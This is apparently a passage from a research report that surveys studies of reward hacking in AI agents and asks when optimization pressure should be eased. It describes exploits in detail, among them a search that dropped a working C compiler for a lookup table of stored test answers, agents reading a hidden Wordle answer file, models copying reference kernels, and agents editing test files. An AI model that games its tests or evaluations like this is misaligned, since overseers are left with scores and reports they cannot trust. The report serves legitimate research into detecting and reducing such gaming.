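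Researchers could know exactly where an exploit appears and still not know when to reduce the optimization pressure, because an exploit at token 400 may follow from a plan the model wrote at token 50. To find the step that matters, they would have to vary the pressure at different positions and compare the finished answers, but the activation study did not vary the pressure.

The amount of reasoning may matter as well as the position within it. In models with 5% or 10% reward-hacking data, the average signal was often higher when they were asked for a chain of thought than when they answered directly. The increase was largest in Llama and Falcon, while Qwen's signal rose less or fell. Models without reward-hacking data showed no such increase.

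### Repeated rounds of feedback

Optimization pressure builds up during an agent's run even if nobody changes a setting, because each round of feedback gives the model another chance to raise its score. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed early on that this can cause exploitation without any training. One copy of a model edited college application essays, and another copy scored them and suggested changes. After five rounds, the researchers compared the model's scores with those of human annotators who used the same rubric.

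With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores stayed high while the human scores fell in the last round. For depth, detail and style, human scores leveled off after one round or declined in the last few. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving in both the judge's and the human scores. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, whose human scores rose again in later rounds. Both models are long out of date, but the experiment collected human ratings at every round, which few later agent studies have done.

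A judge that saw each essay without the earlier conversation gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when the editor and the judge saw different numbers of past rounds. Much of the problem therefore came from their shared history, and a developer could address that by giving the judge a fresh context, without limiting the number of rounds.

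A feedback loop can also cause harm that its score doesn't capture. Pan and colleagues describe a concurrent 2024 study by Alexander Pan and others, in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement and the tweets became more toxic. Stopping such a loop at the highest engagement would not help, because engagement doesn't measure toxicity.

### More attempts and longer searches

Coding agents offer a cleaner test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) introduced impossible coding tasks, in which the tests contradict the instructions. Meek and colleagues later used these tasks. Averaged over the models tested, allowing several submissions with feedback raised cheating on one set of tasks from 33% to 38% and success on the ordinary versions from 80% to 83%. A limit of one submission would therefore remove only about an eighth of the cheating, and would also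 lower success on the ordinary versions.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) followed agents over many more steps. Its 30 tasks range from building a JSON parser to building an operating system kernel. The agent can see tests of individual features, while hidden tests check whether the features work together. The difference between the two pass rates measures how far the visible score overstates the quality of the program.

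More search did not reliably close this gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout and clearly increased at later steps for two of the three coding agents. The worst tenth of cases often got worse as the search continued. With a strategy that kept the best program so far, the typical gap changed less across steps but did not disappear.

In one search run, an agent had to write a C compiler. At one step it produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search later discarded this compiler for a 2,900-line lookup table that recognized the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Stopping at the earlier step would have saved the real compiler, but its visible score of 53% gave no reason to stop.

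In an earlier version of the same work, three leading models from late 2025 tried to speed up 43 programs for graphics processors, known as kernels. The proxy was the kernel's speed on its own, and the true measure was the speed of a full training workload that used it. The gap between the success rates on these two measures grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 of the search to 57.8 at step 100.

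The gap is cumulative, so its growth doesn't show that late steps are more dangerous. If the gap is roughly the share of tasks where the search has permanently settled on an exploit, then each of the first ten steps adds exploits in about 3% of the tasks that don't yet have one. From step 10 to step 100, the share of tasks without an exploit falls from 73.6% to 42.2%, which is only about 0.6% per step, so early steps would be about five times as dangerous as later ones. The rate may also fall because the easiest tasks to exploit went first. Either way, the result supports limiting the total number of steps, but not reducing optimization pressure specifically in late steps.

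A kernel can also be slow in a full workload without any trick, because a real improvement to one part can have no effect on the whole. The measure therefore includes some legitimate improvements that did not carry over to the full workload.

### Timing a self-review

The kernel study also tested self-reviews at different points in the search. In each review, the model checked its history for signs of exploitation, and any warning went into its later instructions. The researchers triggered reviews either at random or after each improvement in the visible score. They repeated the experiment on ten optimization problems, such as scheduling and packing. The table gives the share of runs in which the visible score improved and the true measure did not.

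| When the model reviewed its work | Kernels | Optimization problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after each improvement, an adaptive rule, gave the best result on kernels and the worst on the other problems. Reviews after 15% of steps helped with kernels, but reviews after 10% or 20% did not, for no obvious reason. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effect is sensitive to the trigger and does not carry over between domains. The experiment tested when to warn the model rather than a pressure schedule, since the pressure from the visible score stayed the same in every condition.

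### Where exploitation begins in an agent's run

In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the first step at which an agent showed a tendency to exploit its evaluation. The agents worked on research tasks with a limit of 40 turns or one hour, and were not told to cheat. The researchers could identify a starting point in 51 of the 57 runs with exploitation that they examined, which came from nine models.

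The median starting point was 71% of the way through the run, and 30 of the 51 starting points fell in the final third. If they were spread evenly, about 17 would fall there, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

However, part of this pattern could arise because an agent can submit its work soon after an exploit succeeds, which puts the exploit near the end of the run. If an agent starts exploiting the evaluation at turn 10 and submits at turn 14, the exploit starts 71% of the way through. In a run that used all 40 turns, turn 10 would be only 25% of the way through. Relative position is also hard to use in a schedule, because nobody knows the length of a run in advance. The 71% point is turn 7 of a 10-turn run and turn 28 of a 40-turn run.

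The triggers also suggest that exploitation doesn't follow a fixed timetable. In 27 of the 51 cases, Huang and colleagues linked the start of exploitation to something the agent had observed, such as exposed test labels or a lenient scoring rule. An agent can come across these at any turn. In the other 24, the start appeared in the agent's own reasoning.

Many runs also contain more than one episode of exploitation. *BenchShield* (2026) found exploitation in 314 of 456 agent runs, and 80 of those 314 had at least two independent episodes. Reducing optimization pressure around a single episode would therefore leave another unaffected in about a quarter of the exploiting runs.

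### Exploits that recur after the first

An exploit may be much easier to repeat than to discover. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave agents text games and a simulated file system with planted shortcuts. In one experiment, agents played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier games. A hidden file held the answer, and reading it counted as a hack.

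Two of the five models never read the file. The other three often needed several games to find it, and once they had, they almost always read it again in later games. Reducing the pressure late in such a run would probably achieve little, because the agent already knows where the answer is. Protection would help more before the agent first finds the file, or the developer could clear the agent's memory between games.

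The recurrence could arise because some agents hack more often than others, even if one hack does not cause the next. Suppose one agent reads the file in 80% of games, another never does, and each accounts for half the runs. The average rate is 40%, but the rate after a first hack is 80%, even though no game affects another. Researchers could test whether the first hack matters by erasing it from some agents' memories and seeing whether hacking falls.

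### When a task exceeds the model's ability

Task difficulty may predict exploitation better than the step number does. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write fast GPU kernels over several turns. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model frequently exploited the reward by copying the reference program it was supposed to replace, or by adding code that fell back on that program when the new kernel failed. They suggest that exploitation typically emerges when a task is too hard for the model, because exploits are then likely to be the only answers that earn any reward.

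The training algorithm, GRPO, makes this worse. It subtracts the average reward of each group of answers and divides by the standard deviation. If a share p of the answers earn the same reward and the others earn nothing, each rewarded answer gets a training weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

The researchers' single-turn training used groups of 16 answers. An exploit gets a weight of √15, or about 3.87, when it is the only rewarded answer in its group. If eight honest kernels in the group earn the same reward, its weight falls to 0.88. An exploit is thus reinforced more than four times as strongly when the model cannot yet do the task.

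Some exploitation remained after Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters. The model rewrote only the simple operations and left the computationally demanding ones to the existing library. A stricter check addressed this by giving zero reward for any use of those library functions. They did not test the explanation by varying difficulty alone.

Roth and colleagues tested five levels of difficulty in each of three games and found that hacking increased with difficulty for most models and games. In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, agents cheated more on impossible tasks whose original versions were easier.

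The two results are compatible if difficulty affects both the need to cheat and the ability to do it. In the games, a harder puzzle made honest success less likely but left the hidden file just as easy to read. The impossible coding tasks ruled out honest success at every difficulty level, and an easier codebase may have made a working cheat easier to build. An agent is probably most likely to exploit its reward when honest work is failing and a shortcut is available. This can happen at any turn, so a rule that responds to failed attempts makes more sense than one that counts turns.

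Verbal pressure seems to matter less than optimization pressure. In the games, telling models that they would be punished or replaced for losing had only a marginal effect, and Claude and Gemini hacked less under the stronger threats.

*Kevin* also reports that when training went on too long, the model began to produce repetitive nonsense, first in the final turn and then in earlier ones. A KL penalty slowed learning but did not prevent this. This is only weak evidence that later turns are more vulnerable to exploitation, because the nonsense was a sign of unstable training and earned no extra reward.

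### Permission to give up

Giving an agent an honest alternative can reduce cheating far more than limiting its attempts. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by flagging the task for human attention. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The option slightly reduced success on the ordinary tasks.

Such an option lets the agent choose when to remove pressure, so it works like an adaptive rule that depends on the agent's judgment. It doesn't require predicting when exploitation will begin, but it fails if the agent ignores it.

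Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied how well agents recognize when they can't finish a task without outside help. They blocked solvable repair tasks in twelve ways that only outside help could fix, and marked the step at which each agent had enough evidence to know this. Across eight leading models and 19,371 runs, agents almost always collected the evidence, but 34.0% of the runs that needed help still used up their whole budget. A tool for requesting help cut that share to 6.7%.

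Every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the evidence was sufficient. This is weak support for using that point as a trigger to ease off optimization pressure, because the evidence usually appeared within a few steps, and even requests made at random times would mostly have come after it. The unsafe requests were also workarounds for a blocked task, and such workarounds need not raise any score.

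In a small pilot for *Truthgate* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters could submit its work as "done" or "not done". It hid no failures in 36 runs on impossible tasks. Every run included the "not done" option, so the pilot cannot show whether that option was the reason.

### Diffusion planners

Some agents, such as simulated robots, plan with a diffusion model that produces a whole sequence of actions at once. *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) describes the plan as a table in which each column holds the expected state and the action to take at one moment. The model denoises this table step by step, as an image generator denoises a picture.

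Jeon, Min and Park (2025), in *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner*, write the standard form of reward guidance as

$$\mu_k \;\to\; \mu_k + \alpha\,\Sigma_k\,g,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the model's average prediction for the next version of the plan at denoising step k, $\Sigma_k$ is the variance of that prediction, g is the direction in which the logarithm of the guidance score rises fastest, and α is the guidance strength. As with a picture, even a late push can change the whole plan, including the robot's first move.

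In the usual setup, the variance shrinks as the plan becomes cleaner, so a constant α gives a push that weakens toward the end if the slope g stays about the same size. Reward damping does the opposite, starting with a weak push and ending with a strong one. Anyone comparing schedules would therefore need to measure the push as well as α.

The best constant also varies from task to task. In one of Jeon and colleagues' examples, an agent crossing a maze has to collect gold that lies away from the shortest route. The best constant depends on how far the gold is from the route the model would otherwise take.

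A planner can exploit errors in its model of the environment as well as errors in its reward. Zhang and Guo warn that generated plans may not match how the real environment behaves, so the agent can end up in unexpected states. For example, a maze plan that cuts through a wall could earn a high predicted reward but fail when the agent carries it out. To address this, they train the diffusion model to respect learned rules about how actions change the environment, while Jeon and colleagues search over a varied set of plans. Both papers aim to produce better plans, not to test whether a guidance schedule limits exploitation.

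### Withdrawing support from agents

*Harness Annealing* (Yang, Chai and Wen, 2026) gradually reduces an agent's external support without changing the reward, so despite its title it isn't the kind of schedule this report covers. A harness is the software around a language model that runs its tools, tracks its progress and checks its drafts. Yang and colleagues trained two models on another model's successful runs. They started with runs that had full support, then introduced runs without draft checking, without a prescribed workflow and finally without progress tracking.

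The researchers tested the models on questions about large code repositories, and a judge compared each answer with a reference answer. With tools alone, the smaller model's score on one benchmark rose from 72.0 after the first stage to 77.0 after the third, then fell slightly to 76.3 after the final stage. In a separate test, the model was better at predicting whether to stop or continue when the researchers removed the harness's instructions from its input.

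Neither test measures reward exploitation. A better sense of when to stop might reduce it, since the pressure to continue a hopeless task can lead to cheating, but this is a guess.

Yang and colleagues also trained separate models only on tools-only runs, which provide a partial baseline for comparing gradual withdrawal with constant conditions. When tested with tools alone, the model from the third training stage beat those models by 4.5 and 0.2 points on the two benchmarks at the smaller size, and by 0.5 and 2.2 points at the larger. The order of the stages may not be the cause, because the third-stage model had also received more training.

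### An experiment with equal pressure and different timing

Yang and colleagues' curriculum, which changes support during training, is the only fixed schedule in these agent studies. The self-review experiment tests when to give a warning. The studies of essays, attempts and search length vary or track the total number of rounds, while those of research agents and Wordle record when exploitation began. These studies can suggest a schedule, but testing one would require varying the timing of the pressure while keeping its total the same.

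Researchers could vary the timing of optimization pressure within a run by applying best-of-n to the agent's actions, with a flawed proxy and a schedule that sets n for each turn. In a 40-turn run, using n = 4 throughout gives a total KL divergence of about 25.5 nats by the usual formula. Using n = 8 for 20 turns and n = 1 for the other 20 gives about 24.1 nats, which is close enough for a first comparison. One group of agents would get the n = 8 turns first, another would get them last, and a third would have n = 4 throughout. Because an agent may have only a few plausible actions at some turns, the researchers would need to measure the actual divergence and adjust n so that the groups match.

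The experiment would also need several constant settings for comparison. An adaptive group could switch to n = 1 after a set number of failed tests. Every group should have the same turn limit and option to give up, because either can change the cheating rate on its own.

Hidden tests that play no part in choosing actions or tuning the schedules would measure the true outcome. Ordinary tasks would show how much each schedule reduces honest success, and impossible tasks would show how often agents cheat. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) offers a template for the impossible tasks: 20 small Python problems that agents attempt with and without repeated failure. It counts a run as cheating if the agent edits the test file, or if its program passes the contradictory test after the researchers restore the original tests.

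Smaller effects take more runs to detect. The researchers would need about 1,430 independent runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in cheating from 38% to 33% at the usual 5% significance level. A drop from 50% to 30% would take about 90 per group. Repeated runs of the same 20 tasks are not independent, so the larger experiment would need many more tasks.

Small tasks are cheap to run. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, one set of 240 runs cost about $21. At that rate, four groups of 1,430 runs each would cost roughly $500, not counting the cost of proposing extra actions. But an agent may finish such tasks in too few turns for timing to matter much. The longer tasks in *SpecBench* cost about $19 per run, so the same four groups would cost about $109,000.
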